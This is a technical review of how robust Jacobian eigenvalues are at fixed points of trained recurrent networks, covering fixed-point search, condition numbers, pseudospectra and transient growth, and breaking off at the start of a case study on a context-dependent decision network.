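# Robustness of Jacobian eigenvalues at fixed points of trained recurrent networks

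## Fixed points, Jacobians and what their eigenvalues are taken to show

A recurrent neural network has feedback connections, so its activity depends on its own earlier activity as well as on the current input. Engineers have built such networks to classify text and recognize speech, and neuroscientists use them as models of brain circuits. Training adjusts the connection weights until the outputs are right, but it doesn't show how the network produces them. To find out, researchers often treat the trained network as a dynamical system. They look for fixed points, which are states where the activity stops changing, and approximate the network near each one by a linear system. They then interpret the eigenvalues of that system's matrix, the Jacobian, as signs of memory, decay or oscillation. Many published explanations of trained networks rely on these eigenvalues, so it matters how robust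 they are to small errors, imprecisely located fixed points and different random starts to training.

### From the update rule to the Jacobian

Write h(t) for the state of the network at step t (a list of N numbers, one per unit) and x(t) for the input at that step. The whole network is then one rule that repeats at every step:

h(t) = F(h(t−1), x(t))

In the simplest architecture, called a vanilla network, F multiplies the old state and the input by weight matrices, adds a constant and passes the result through a function such as tanh. Gated architectures such as the GRU and the LSTM add multipliers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state the network keeps at each step. N is often in the hundreds. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, for example, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) used GRUs with 256 units to sort news articles and reviews. Researchers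 can't plot a flow in 256 dimensions, so they look for special points in it.

When the input is held constant at c, a fixed point is a state p with F(p, c) = p, so a network that starts at p stays there. Whether a state is a fixed point depends on c, which the analyst chooses. Aitken and colleagues set c to zero. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) set only the fluctuating inputs to zero and left on the inputs that set the conditions of a task. For example, in a task where the network had to add up one of two noisy signals, they left on the cue for the relevant signal and set both signals to zero.

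Near a fixed point F is close to a linear function. Let d(t) = h(t) − p be the displacement from the fixed point. A first-order Taylor expansion gives

d(t) ≈ J d(t−1) + B (x(t) − c)

J is the N × N Jacobian matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of unit i's next value with respect to unit j's current value. B is the corresponding matrix of derivatives with respect to the input. The terms dropped from the expansion grow with the square of the displacement, so the approximation is accurate only near p. If p is only approximately fixed, a constant F(p, c) − p also remains and shifts the state at every step.

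How far the approximation holds needs to be measured. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) found that when they ran the linear system forward for many steps, errors accumulated until its trajectory diverged from the network's. They had to restart it from the network's true state at every step. They also point out that a list of fixed points does not include a rule for choosing which one applies to a given state. In their comparison, they used the nearest.

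### Searching for states that hardly move

Running a network forward leads to stable fixed points, and running it backward leads to points that repel in every direction. Neither finds saddles, which attract along some directions and repel along others. Sussillo and Barak (2013), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed a search that does. They define a single number q, half the squared speed of the network. For an update rule in discrete steps this is

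q(h) = ½ ‖h − F(h, c)‖²

which is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. The weights stay as training left them, and an optimizer changes the state h so as to lower q. Because q can have many minima, they run the optimizer many times, usually from states that the network visited while doing its task. They keep the end points whose q falls below a cutoff, then compute J and its eigenvalues at each.

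Sussillo and Barak's first large example was a 1,000-unit network with three outputs. Each output had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its own input, so there were eight possible memories. A search from 600 starting states found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each memory. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the last two had four unstable directions and no obvious role. To check that the sixteen saddles take part in switching between memories, Sussillo and Barak picked one transition and varied the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1. With larger pulses, the state passed closer to the saddle and eventually crossed to the new memory. This is better evidence than the count of unstable eigenvalues because it comes from an intervention on the full nonlinear network.

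A search can also end at a slow point, where q is small but not zero. Sussillo and Barak deliberately keep such points when the linear term of the expansion is larger than both the constant and quadratic terms. Much of the later literature uses "fixed point" for both exact fixed points and slow points. Aitken and colleagues, for example, use it for a state that stays roughly constant for about the length of an average phrase. This looser usage is convenient, but it leaves unclear whether an exact fixed point exists nearby.

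Definitions of q also differ. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, divide the squared speed by N, whereas Sussillo and Barak divide it by 2. Smith and colleagues use no factor, and Aitken and colleagues define q with 1/N but minimize a version with ½. These factors don't move the minima, but they change which speeds a given cutoff admits. In a network of 256 units, a cutoff of 10⁻⁸ admits speeds up to 0.0016 per step with the factor 1/N, about eleven times the limit of 0.00014 with the factor ½.

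The cutoffs are further apart still:

- The sentiment study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues used 10⁻⁸, and other thresholds gave similar results.
- *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery* (2023), on latent models of neural activity, used 0.007, although the points above that line were in practice much faster than those below it.
- *JEDI* (2026) used 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for recordings from motor cortex.
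- *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) ranked about 1,000 slow points by speed and computed eigenvalues at the slowest 100.

These systems have different units of time and scales of activity, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, a state that counts as a fixed point in one paper could easily fail the criterion used in another.

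A strict cutoff does not help find points that the search never reaches. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000 starting states to try to collect every sufficiently slow point, whether or not it was a minimum of q. Using more starting states improves coverage but does not guarantee that every point is found. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) gives an exact method that does guarantee this for piecewise-linear networks whose connection matrix has low rank. In the same paper, an approximate method that jumps between linear regions of the state space, rather than minimizing q, missed some of the 17 fixed points of a 128-unit network.

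### Reading the eigenvalues

With the input held at c, the displacement after k steps is Jᵏ d(0). If d(0) lies along an eigenvector of J with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies it by λ, so after k steps it is λᵏ d(0). The standard interpretations of the eigenvalues all follow from this. Continuous-time networks, where F gives the rate of change of the state instead of the next state, have a parallel set of interpretations. *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics* (Pollock, 2020) covers these for systems in one and two dimensions.

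| Discrete time | Continuous time | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus below 1 | Real part below 0 | The displacement shrinks and the network loses the information in it |
| Modulus near 1 | Real part near 0 | The displacement persists: slow memory |
| Modulus above 1 | Real part above 0 | The displacement grows: an unstable direction |
| Complex pair | Complex pair | The state rotates, by the angle of λ per step or at a frequency equal to the imaginary part |

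An eigenvalue of 0 erases a displacement in one step in discrete time but preserves it indefinitely in continuous time. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) therefore treats continuous-time eigenvalues near 0 as marking the dimensions that can integrate inputs and hold them. The corresponding discrete-time eigenvalue is λ = exp(μΔt), where μ is the continuous-time eigenvalue and Δt is the length of a step.

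Modes whose eigenvalues have the same modulus can persist in different ways. A mode with an eigenvalue near +1 holds its value, one with an eigenvalue near −1 flips sign at every step, and one with a complex eigenvalue near the unit circle keeps rotating. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* reports only the largest modulus, which does not distinguish these cases.

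Researchers usually summarize memory by the time constant, 1/|log|λ||, which is the number of steps in which a mode shrinks or grows by a factor of e. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives about 9 steps, 0.99 gives about 100, and 0.999 gives about 1,000. Close to the unit circle, a change of less than 0.01 in λ therefore separates a network that retains the start of a long paragraph from one that loses it before the end. The time constant is sensitive even to the third decimal place of λ, and when J is non-normal, an error in J can move λ by considerably more than the size of the error.

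### What left and right eigenvectors contribute

Each eigenvalue comes with two eigenvectors. The right eigenvector r satisfies Jr = λr, and the left eigenvector ℓ satisfies ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ. When J has a full set of them, and their scaling makes ℓᵀr = 1 for each pair, the powers of J split into separate modes:

Jᵏ = λ₁ᵏ r₁ℓ₁ᵀ + λ₂ᵏ r₂ℓ₂ᵀ + … + λₙᵏ rₙℓₙᵀ

Suppose an input perturbs the state by a small vector v. After k steps, one mode contributes λᵏ (ℓᵀv) r to the state. The product ℓᵀv sets how strongly the perturbation excites the mode, λᵏ sets how much of the mode remains, and r is the direction in which it appears. In a normal matrix, the left and right eigenvectors of a mode point the same way, so the mode responds best to perturbations along the direction in which it appears. The Jacobians of trained networks need not be normal. Maheswaranathan and colleagues note in their population study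 that the right eigenvectors need not be orthogonal, and that the local linear dynamics can be complicated as a result.

Two units are enough to see it. Let unit 1 keep 0.99 of its value at each step and also receive the full value of unit 2, while unit 2 keeps half of its own:

J = [0.99, 1; 0, 0.5]

The eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.5. The slow mode has right eigenvector (1, 0), so it appears only in unit 1, and its left eigenvector ℓ is about (1, 2.04). A kick v of size 1 to unit 2 therefore excites the slow mode with amplitude ℓᵀv = 2.04, even though the kick is orthogonal to the mode's right eigenvector. After ten steps unit 2 is close to zero and unit 1 is at about 1.84, so the network has stored and enlarged the kick although both eigenvalues are below 1. Someone looking only at the right eigenvectors would expect the network to lose the kick within a few steps.

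### Line attractors, slow manifolds and limit cycles

A line attractor is a curve of fixed points that attracts nearby states. Because a state on the curve stays where it is, a network can use its position to store a continuous quantity, such as the running balance of evidence, with each new input moving the state a little way along the curve. Let p(s) be the fixed point at position s, so that F(p(s), c) = p(s) for every s. Differentiating with respect to s gives J p′(s) = p′(s), where J is the Jacobian at p(s). The tangent to the curve is therefore a right eigenvector with eigenvalue exactly 1 at every point. In the standard case all the other eigenvalues have modulus below 1, which pulls nearby states towards the curve.

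A slow manifold is an attracting curve or surface along which the state drifts slowly, whether or not it contains fixed points. Sussillo and Barak found one in a 100-unit network trained to output the average of the last two input pulses, a task that requires storing two numbers. The slow points formed a two-dimensional sheet, and each had two eigenvalues near 0 (the network was continuous-time), as points on a plane of fixed points would. But the sheet had only two fixed points. When they ran the network for 1,000 seconds from points on the sheet, the state drifted, though hardly at all within the 30 seconds or so of a normal trial. The drift made no difference to the task, but it would have been wrong to say that the network contained a plane of fixed points, and no one could have told this from the eigenvalues alone.

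Exact lines and rings of fixed points may be rare. Jordan, Sokol and Park conjectured that a GRU can only approximate them, because they require infinitely many fixed points.

A limit cycle is an isolated closed orbit, and a stable one produces sustained oscillation. The eigenvalues are less direct evidence here, because the orbit does not pass through the fixed point where J is computed. An unstable complex pair at a fixed point inside the orbit shows that the state spirals outward from that point. A linear system would spiral outward forever, so whether the network's trajectory settles onto a closed orbit depends on the nonlinear terms.

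### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees

The Hartman–Grobman theorem provides the theoretical support for studying a nonlinear network through its linearization. It applies to hyperbolic fixed points, where no eigenvalue has modulus 1. If F is smooth and invertible at such a point, a continuous, invertible change of coordinates maps nearby trajectories of the nonlinear system onto those of the linear one. A point that is attracting in the linearization is therefore also attracting in the network, and the same holds for saddles. Smith and colleagues cite the theorem to justify the method, and add that non-hyperbolic points are a potential problem in theory but have not seemed to matter much in practice.

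A line attractor is made of non-hyperbolic points, since each of them has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. Three one-dimensional rules show why the theorem has to exclude them:

- h → h − h³
- h → h + h³
- h → h

The update rules h − h³, h + h³ and h all have a fixed point at 0 with derivative 1, so their linearizations there are identical. A small displacement from 0 slowly decays under the first rule and grows under the second. Under the third, every state is a fixed point, which is the one-dimensional version of a line attractor. These differences come from the cubic term, which linearization discards.

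The argument still fails if the eigenvalue is 0.999 instead of 1. If all the other eigenvalues also have modulus below 1, the theorem applies, but it implies that the fixed point is isolated and that nearby states eventually return to it instead of staying where they are. The theorem also does not determine how fast they return. A continuous distortion can map a mode that halves at every step onto one that loses a thousandth at every step, because both contract. A claim that a network holds information for 1,000 steps therefore needs other support, such as a check that the linear approximation stays accurate for that long.

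### Three ways for a reading to fail

Eigenvalues alone can miss temporary growth. In the two-unit example, both modes decay, yet the kick nearly doubles before it fades. This growth can be much larger in networks with hundreds of units and eigenvectors far from orthogonal, where the computed eigenvalues may also be sensitive to small errors in J.

An eigenvalue of J may not belong to a real fixed point, because the optimizer returns a state with a low q, and J has eigenvalues at every state, fixed or not. An eigenvalue near 1 at a slow point may reflect a line attractor, a slow manifold with a few fixed points on it, or a place where the network only slows down as it passes through.

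An eigenvalue spectrum comes from one set of weights and may not recur in other networks trained on the same task. Training again from another seed, or with a GRU instead of a vanilla network, gives different weights that may do the task equally well. Maheswaranathan and colleagues explain why this matters to neuroscientists. Finding the same property in a model and a brain may be a clue to how the brain is wired if that property varies with architecture, but if every network that solves the task has it, the task alone would explain the match.

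## How small errors in a non-normal Jacobian move its eigenvalues

Take a network of two units whose Jacobian at some fixed point is

A = [0.9, 10; 0, 0.8]

Each unit keeps most of its own value at every step, and unit 1 also receives ten times the value of unit 2. The matrix is triangular, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, 0.9 and 0.8. These are usually interpreted as two modes that decay with time constants of about 9.5 and 4.5 steps. An error of one or two thousandths in the lower-left entry is enough to change that interpretation, even though the matrix has an entry of 10. If the lower-left entry were 0.002 instead of 0, the eigenvalues would be exactly 1 and 0.7, which would usually be interpreted as a line attractor. If it were −0.001, they would be the complex pair 0.85 ± 0.087i, which suggests oscillation.

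With an error e in the lower-left corner, the eigenvalues are 0.85 ± √(0.0025 + 10e), so the 10 in the upper-right corner multiplies the error. Nobody can spot this amplification by eye in a Jacobian with hundreds of rows, so we need a general formula.

### The first-order shift

Suppose J has an eigenvalue λ that is not repeated, with right eigenvector r and left eigenvector ℓ. Write ℓ* for the conjugate transpose of ℓ, which for a real vector is just ℓᵀ. Add an error τE, where E is a fixed matrix and τ is a small number, and let the eigenvalue and right eigenvector vary with τ. Greenbaum, Li and Overton (2019), in *First-order Perturbation Theory for Eigenvalues and Eigenvectors*, give a short derivation of what happens. Differentiating (J + τE) r = λr at τ = 0 gives

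Er + Jr′ = λ′r + λr′

Multiply on the left by ℓ*. Because ℓ*J = λℓ*, the two terms in r′ cancel, which leaves

λ′ = ℓ*Er / (ℓ*r)

To first order, an error E shifts an eigenvalue with left eigenvector ℓ and right eigenvector r by ℓ*Er/(ℓ*r). If ℓ and r have length 1, this shift is at most ‖E‖/|ℓ*r|, where ‖E‖ is the largest factor by which E stretches any vector. The number 1/|ℓ*r| is the eigenvalue condition number, which Greenbaum and colleagues credit to James Wilkinson. If the eigenvectors are real, the condition number is the reciprocal of the cosine of the angle between them. In a symmetric matrix, the left and right eigenvectors coincide, so the condition number is 1.

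For the eigenvalue 0.9 of A, r = (1, 0) and ℓ is proportional to (1, 100). These vectors are 89.4 degrees apart, so the condition number is about 100. The eigenvalue 0.8 has the same condition number. By the formula, 0.9 is most sensitive to the lower-left entry of A. To first order, an error e there shifts it by 100e, an error e in the upper-left entry shifts it by e, and an error in either right-hand entry doesn't shift it.

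| Lower-left entry | First-order prediction for 0.9 | Actual eigenvalues | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.8 | Two decaying modes |
| 0.0001 | 0.91 | 0.909 and 0.791 | Two decaying modes |
| 0.002 | 1.1 | 1 and 0.7 | Line attractor |
| −0.00025 | 0.875 | 0.85, twice | One repeated decay rate |
| −0.001 | 0.8 | 0.85 ± 0.087i | Damped oscillation |

The first-order prediction is good for the smallest error and poor for the others. The predicted shift is twice the true shift when the entry is 0.002, and the prediction misses the complex pair. First-order formulas are accurate only when the shift is small compared with the distance to the next eigenvalue, which is 0.1 here.

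When the corner entry reaches −0.00025, the two eigenvalues meet. Their left and right eigenvectors are then orthogonal, so the condition number is infinite. Karow (2006) shows that when eigenvalues merge, an error of size ε can move them by roughly a constant times ε^(1/m), where m depends on how they merge. Here m is 2, so the shift grows with the square root of the error. Changing the corner entry by a further 0.00001 moves the eigenvalues by 0.01, a thousand times as much.

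The apparent oscillation is too heavily damped to observe in any case. Its eigenvalues have modulus 0.854, which gives a time constant of 6.4 steps, while their angle implies a period of about 62 steps. The amplitude therefore falls by a factor of about 17,000 over one period. Reporting the period of such a pair without its modulus is misleading.

The error changes the eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. In A, a kick of size 1 to unit 2 excites the slow mode with amplitude 100. Putting 0.002 in the corner reduces that amplitude to 33 but barely turns the right eigenvector, from (1, 0) to (1, 0.01). A plot of where the mode appears in the state would therefore look the same before and after the error, even though the estimate of how strongly the input drives the mode has fallen by two thirds.

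The diagonal matrix diag(0.9, 0.8) has the same eigenvalues as A, but none of the changes in the table move them. This slightly overstates the matrix's robustness, because changing a single off-diagonal entry never affects the eigenvalues of a diagonal matrix. Still, no error of size 0.002 can move either eigenvalue by more than 0.002, whichever entries it affects. An error must have size at least 0.1 to produce an eigenvalue of 1, and must exceed 0.05 to produce a complex pair. For A, changes of 0.002 and a little over 0.00025 are enough.

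### A bound for errors of any size

The first-order formula may be inaccurate unless the error is tiny, but the Bauer–Fike theorem (1960) gives a bound that holds for an error E of any size. If J = VΛV⁻¹, where the columns of V are the right eigenvectors of J and Λ is the diagonal matrix of its eigenvalues, then every eigenvalue of J + E lies within κ(V)‖E‖ of some eigenvalue of J. Here κ(V) = ‖V‖‖V⁻¹‖ is the condition number of V.

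When J is normal, V can be chosen with orthonormal columns, which makes κ(V) equal to 1. For A, with eigenvectors of length 1, κ(V) is about 200, so an error of size 0.002 can move the eigenvalues by at most 0.4. The actual shift was 0.1, a quarter of the bound. The bound is most useful when κ(V) is small, because it then guarantees that small errors cannot move the eigenvalues far.

Bauer–Fike bounds the distance from each new eigenvalue to the nearest old one, but it doesn't pair them one-to-one. In a symmetric matrix, an error of size ε moves each eigenvalue by at most ε when the old and new eigenvalues are paired in order. Embree and Carden (2012), in *Pseudospectra and Nonnormal Dynamical Systems*, warn against reading Bauer–Fike as the same guarantee. They give a 3 × 3 normal matrix where every new eigenvalue is within ε of some old one, but no one-to-one pairing keeps all the distances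 within ε. This effect is mild, much smaller than the hundredfold amplification in A.

### The pseudospectrum

One number for the whole matrix can't show which eigenvalues are fragile or where they might go. The pseudospectrum does. For a given ε, it is the set of complex numbers z that are eigenvalues of J + E for some E with ‖E‖ < ε. Trying out every E is impossible, but an equivalent definition uses the resolvent, the matrix (zI − J)⁻¹:

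z is in the ε-pseudospectrum when ‖(zI − J)⁻¹‖ > 1/ε

The norm of the resolvent, (zI − J)⁻¹, is taken to be infinite when z is an eigenvalue of J, because zI − J then has no inverse. If z is not an eigenvalue but the norm is very large, zI − J is close to a matrix with no inverse, and some small change to J will make z an eigenvalue. The norm equals 1 divided by the smallest singular value of zI − J, so software can compute that value on a grid of points and draw contours. Embree and Carden describe a method that first makes J triangular, after which each grid point takes on the order of N² operations instead of N³. This takes little compute for a network of a few hundred units.

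Try z = 1 with the matrix A:

(I − A)⁻¹ = [10, 500; 0, 5]

The resolvent (zI − A)⁻¹ has norm about 500 at z = 1, so the smallest error that can produce an eigenvalue of 1 has size about 1/500 = 0.002. *Pseudospectra* (Embree, 2017) shows how to construct such an error for a Jacobian J by multiplying the smallest singular value of zI − J by the outer product of the matching singular vectors. For A, this gives almost exactly 0.002 in the lower-left corner and almost zero elsewhere, so the example at the start was close to the worst case.

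For the normal matrix diag(0.9, 0.8), the resolvent norm at 1 is only 10. The ε-pseudospectrum of any matrix contains the disc of radius ε around each eigenvalue. If the matrix is normal, it consists of exactly these discs, but otherwise it can extend far beyond them.

A third equivalent definition bears directly on slow memory. A number z is in the ε-pseudospectrum when some vector v of length 1 satisfies ‖Jv − zv‖ < ε, which makes v almost an eigenvector. In A, the vector (1, 0.01) is almost an eigenvector for z = 1, since one step changes it by only 0.002. Its first coordinate keeps 85% of its initial value after five steps and 59% after ten, whereas a mode with eigenvalue 0.9 would keep 59% and 35%. The displacement eventually decays, as it must given the eigenvalues, but over a short trial the network retains more of it than the eigenvalues would lead one to expect. An analyst who saw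 an eigenvalue near 1 in a slightly wrong Jacobian would therefore be partly right about the network's behaviour.

### Growth before decay

If the linear system starts at (0, 1), with unit 2 active and unit 1 silent, then after k steps the first coordinate is 100(0.9ᵏ − 0.8ᵏ) and the second is 0.8ᵏ. The first coordinate is 10 after one step and peaks at 26.9 after six. The state vector stays longer than it was at the start until step 44, even though both eigenvalues are below 1.

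The growth happens because two large eigenvector components nearly cancel at first and then stop cancelling. The vector (0, 1) is 100 times the eigenvector (1, 0) minus the eigenvector (100, −1). Both terms are about 100 long and point in nearly the same direction, so subtracting one from the other leaves a short vector. The term belonging to the eigenvalue 0.8 then decays faster, so it cancels less of the other. Embree and Carden give a continuous-time example in which the starting point (1, 1) is about 112 times one eigenvector minus 111 times the other, and the solution grows to a length of about 77 before it decays.

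When V exists, a bound similar to Bauer–Fike limits the growth to ‖Jᵏ‖ ≤ κ(V)ρᵏ, where ρ is the largest modulus of any eigenvalue. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) applies this bound to the updates of a training algorithm, but the algebra is the same for a network's state. If ρ = 1 − δ, growth can last for about log κ(V)/δ steps. With κ(V) = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, that is roughly 700 steps of growth that can't be predicted from the eigenvalues alone. For A the estimate is 53 steps, not far above the actual 44.

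Those are upper limits, and a matrix with a large κ(V) need not reach them. The resolvent, (zI − J)⁻¹, gives a lower limit. For |z| > 1, it equals the sum of Jᵏ/zᵏ⁺¹ over all k ≥ 0. If no power of J stretched any vector more than M-fold, the norm of this sum could not exceed M/(|z| − 1). For A at z = 1.14, the norm is about 123, so some displacement must grow by a factor of at least 0.14 × 123, or about 17.

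Growth in the linear system also weakens the case for linearizing. When a displacement grows 27-fold, the dropped quadratic terms can grow about 700-fold. Embree and Carden describe a nonlinear heat equation whose linearization is stable, but in which a small initial state grows enough for the nonlinear term to dominate. The Hartman–Grobman theorem still holds in such a case, but the neighbourhood it covers may be too small to include the displacements that inputs produce.

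Theorists of neural circuits have long considered transient growth a possible mechanism for amplifying signals. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) tests for it using the symmetric part of the connectivity, (W + Wᵀ)/2. In a continuous-time network with unit leak, some displacements grow at first if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix exceeds 1, whatever the eigenvalues of W. *From synaptic interactions to collective dynamics in random neuronal networks models* (2018) traces the early growth to overlaps between eigenvectors of different modes, which a plot of eigenvalues doesn't show.

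The Continuous Thought Machine is a recurrent model that processes a single image over a series of internal steps. At its fixed points, *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) found a median spectral radius (the largest eigenvalue modulus) of 0.15, but a median largest singular value of 3.2, with a maximum of 74. The eigenvalues alone suggest that perturbations almost vanish within a step or two, yet a typical Jacobian stretches some displacement threefold in a single step. The fixed point moves during processing, and the state followed it one update behind, as expected of a strongly attracting point. The conclusion that the fixed point attracts therefore held despite the strong non-normality, which does rule out a claim that every displacement shrinks from the first step.

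Eigenvalue sensitivity and transient growth usually occur together because nearly parallel eigenvectors cause both. *Nonnormality and pseudospectra* (Trefethen, 2018) explains that highly non-normal matrices have eigenvalues that are sensitive to errors, while the eigenvalues of near-normal matrices are insensitive to errors and closely tied to behaviour.

### Where the non-normality comes from

In a vanilla tanh network, h(t) = tanh(Wh(t−1) + Ux(t) + b), where W and U are weight matrices and b is a constant. The chain rule gives the Jacobian at a fixed point as

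J = DW

where D is a diagonal matrix of slopes. The slope of unit i is dᵢ = 1 − hᵢ². It is 1 when the unit is silent and close to 0 when the unit saturates near +1 or −1. *A mathematical analysis of the effects of Hebbian learning rules* (2007) uses the same factorization to show that the spectral radius of J is at most the largest slope times ‖W‖, so saturating every unit pulls all the eigenvalues towards 0.

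Saturating only some of the units has a different effect. Suppose W is symmetric, the most favourable case. DW multiplies each row of W by its own slope, and unless the slopes are equal the result is generally neither symmetric nor normal. It is, however, a symmetric matrix in disguise:

DW = D^½ (D^½ W D^½) D^−½

The matrix in brackets is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues and an orthogonal matrix Q of eigenvectors. J has the same eigenvalues, and V = D^½Q is a valid eigenvector matrix for it. Q doesn't affect the condition number, so

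κ(V) = √(dmax/dmin)

where dmax and dmin are the largest and smallest slopes. If one unit is silent and another sits at 0.995, the slopes are 1 and about 0.01, and κ(V) is 10. By Bauer–Fike, an error in J can then move an eigenvalue by up to ten times its own size, although W is perfectly symmetric.

A two-unit network can nearly reach this bound. Suppose the units excite each other with weight 9 and have slopes 1 and 0.01. A suitable b makes any such state a fixed point. Then J = [0, 9; 0.09, 0], and its eigenvalues are 0.9 and −0.9, each with condition number 5.05. Raising the 0.09 entry by 0.01 moves the eigenvalue at 0.9 to 0.949, a shift of nearly five times the error.

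When W is symmetric, the Jacobian's eigenvalues are real, so the network can't begin to oscillate through a complex pair crossing the unit circle. *Chaos and Asymptotical Stability in Discrete-time Neural Networks* proves this for a related class of networks, where a fixed point can change stability only through an eigenvalue of +1 or −1. Any complex pair among the computed eigenvalues of a symmetric tanh network's Jacobian must therefore be an error.

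With ReLU units, which output 0 for negative input, slopes can be exactly 0 and κ(V) has no finite bound. Two ReLU units that excite each other with weight 1, with the second switched off, have J = [0, 1; 0, 0]. This matrix has a repeated eigenvalue of 0 but only one independent eigenvector, so it has no invertible V. An error of 0.0001 in its lower-left entry moves the eigenvalues to ±0.01.

The non-normality of DW depends on how distance is measured. In *Euclidean Contractivity of Neural Networks with Symmetric Weights*, Centorrino, Gokhale and colleagues (2023) study continuous-time networks with symmetric W and slopes between 0 and 1. If the largest eigenvalue α of W lies between 0 and 1, they construct a single weighted distance in which any two trajectories approach each other at rate 1 − α or faster at every state, so there is no transient growth. But Embree and Carden insist on using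 the distance that is physically relevant to the application. Here that distance should be based on the activities of individual units, because noise, inputs and readouts act on those activities and experimenters measure them. A downstream unit still receives a 27-fold pulse even if the pulse does not grow in another distance.

Training doesn't usually keep W symmetric, so the weights also add non-normality. The measurements on feedforward chains below quantify this contribution. In gated networks, the multipliers also depend on the state, which adds further terms to J.

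### Why the eigenvalues of one network are usually right

The strongest reason to trust published spectra, despite this sensitivity, is that researchers rarely estimate J from noisy measurements. They have the weights, so automatic differentiation can compute every entry of J almost to machine precision. A standard eigenvalue routine then returns the exact eigenvalues of a matrix that differs from J by roughly machine precision times ‖J‖. For A in double precision, this difference is around 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, and a condition number of 100 turns it into an eigenvalue error of around 2 × 10⁻¹³. The corner entry of A is in fact 0, and the network has no line attractor.

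Rounding can still produce wrong eigenvalues in extreme cases. Embree and Carden take a problem from control theory whose matrix has exact eigenvalues −1, −2 and so on down to −N. Its entries are all integers, so a computer stores it without error, but standard software returns wrong eigenvalues as N grows. At N = 11 the norm of the matrix is 5 × 10⁸, which makes the effective rounding error about 10⁻⁷, and the eigenvectors are far enough from orthogonal to amplify it visibly. Trained networks seem unlikely to become this sensitive by accident. The largest norm in the Continuous Thought Machine is 74, and at that norm double-precision rounding would shift an eigenvalue by 0.001 only if the condition number were in the tens of billions.

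Many networks run in single precision, where rounding can change an eigenvalue of a matrix like A by about 0.0001. This error is harmless for an eigenvalue of 0.9, but for one of 0.999 it means the time constant could be anywhere from about 900 to 1,100 steps. Converting the weights to double precision before computing J removes the problem with almost no extra computation.

The argument covers one given network at one given state, not a Jacobian fitted to recorded neural activity, where errors of a few thousandths would be very small.

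### When the claim extends to other states or other networks

Papers usually claim more than that one matrix has certain eigenvalues. They may claim that the network has slow memory, which implies that states near the fixed point behave similarly, or that networks solve the task in this way, which implies that other weights would give a similar result. J differs between states and between networks, so the condition number matters even when each J is computed exactly.

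Moving to a nearby state changes the slopes and leaves the weights alone. If slope i changes by a fraction δᵢ, the change in J is E = ΔJ, where Δ is the diagonal matrix of these fractions. Since Jr = λr, the first-order formula becomes

shift = λ · ℓ*Δr / (ℓ*r)

For A, only unit 1 appears in r, so the shift is 0.9 times the fractional change in unit 1's slope. A 1% change moves the eigenvalue of 0.9 by 0.009. The condition number of 100 does not affect the shift, because rescaling the rows of A leaves the 0 in the corner at 0. No nearby state of this network can have the Jacobian with a line attractor.

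The symmetric pair with weight 9 is far more fragile in this respect, despite its smaller condition number. Moving the saturated unit from 0.995 to 0.996 reduces its slope by a fifth, from about 0.010 to 0.008. The eigenvalue then drops from 0.90 to 0.80, which halves the time constant. An approximate fixed point can therefore have noticeably different eigenvalues from those of the exact fixed point nearby, a problem that arises with the decision network in the next section.

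Changing the weights allows more kinds of error. If unit 2 of the network behind A has slope 0.5, a new connection of weight 0.004 from unit 1 to unit 2 puts 0.002 in the corner of J. Further training could easily add such a connection. A change in the weights normally moves the fixed point and changes the slopes too, so the full effect on J is larger or smaller than the effect of the change in W alone. The differences between networks trained from different seeds are too large to treat as small perturbations, and no condition number can predict them. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports this kind of variety among trained networks.

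The pseudospectrum overstates how far small weight changes can move the eigenvalues, because it allows every perturbation E of J below a given size. Some of these are complex matrices, which no change to real weights can produce, and others have nonzero entries where the architecture has no connection. The pseudospectrum also doesn't account for the slopes of the activation functions. If a unit's slope is 0.01, changing its row of J by 0.002 requires changing the weights in that row by 0.2. If a ReLU unit is off, no small change to its incoming weights will alter its row at all. Restricting E to changes that the network allows gives a smaller set, which numerical analysts call a structured pseudospectrum.

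A small ordinary pseudospectrum is good evidence that the eigenvalues are robust. A large one is a reason to check directly, by recomputing J at states the network visits, after small changes to its weights, and in networks trained from other seeds. If the eigenvalue stays near 1 in all of these cases, it matters little that some arbitrary matrix E would have moved it.

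## The context-dependent decision network: a line attractor or one stable fixed point

Perhaps the best-known line attractor in a trained network comes from a study of decisions in monkeys, *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (Mante, Sussillo and colleagues, 2013). Two macaques watched a field of moving red and green dots. On each trial, a cue told the monkey whether to judge the direction of motion or the more common colour. The monkey had to ignore the other signal and answer by looking at one of two targets.

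Recordings showed that the irrelevant signal still reached prefrontal cortex. In one monkey, strong motion that the animal was supposed to ignore moved the population's activity further along the direction representing motion than relevant motion of medium strength did, yet it had almost no effect on the choice. Mante and colleagues concluded that the same circuit selects and accumulates the evidence, and they trained a recurrent network on a similar task to find out how.

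### The line-attractor account

The network receives two noisy sensory signals, one for motion and one for colour, and a context input that marks one of them as relevant. At the end of the stimulus, its output must be +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the relevant signal. Although training did not prescribe a method, the trained network's output was essentially the running total of the relevant signal, up to a bound, and the irrelevant signal had no effect on it.

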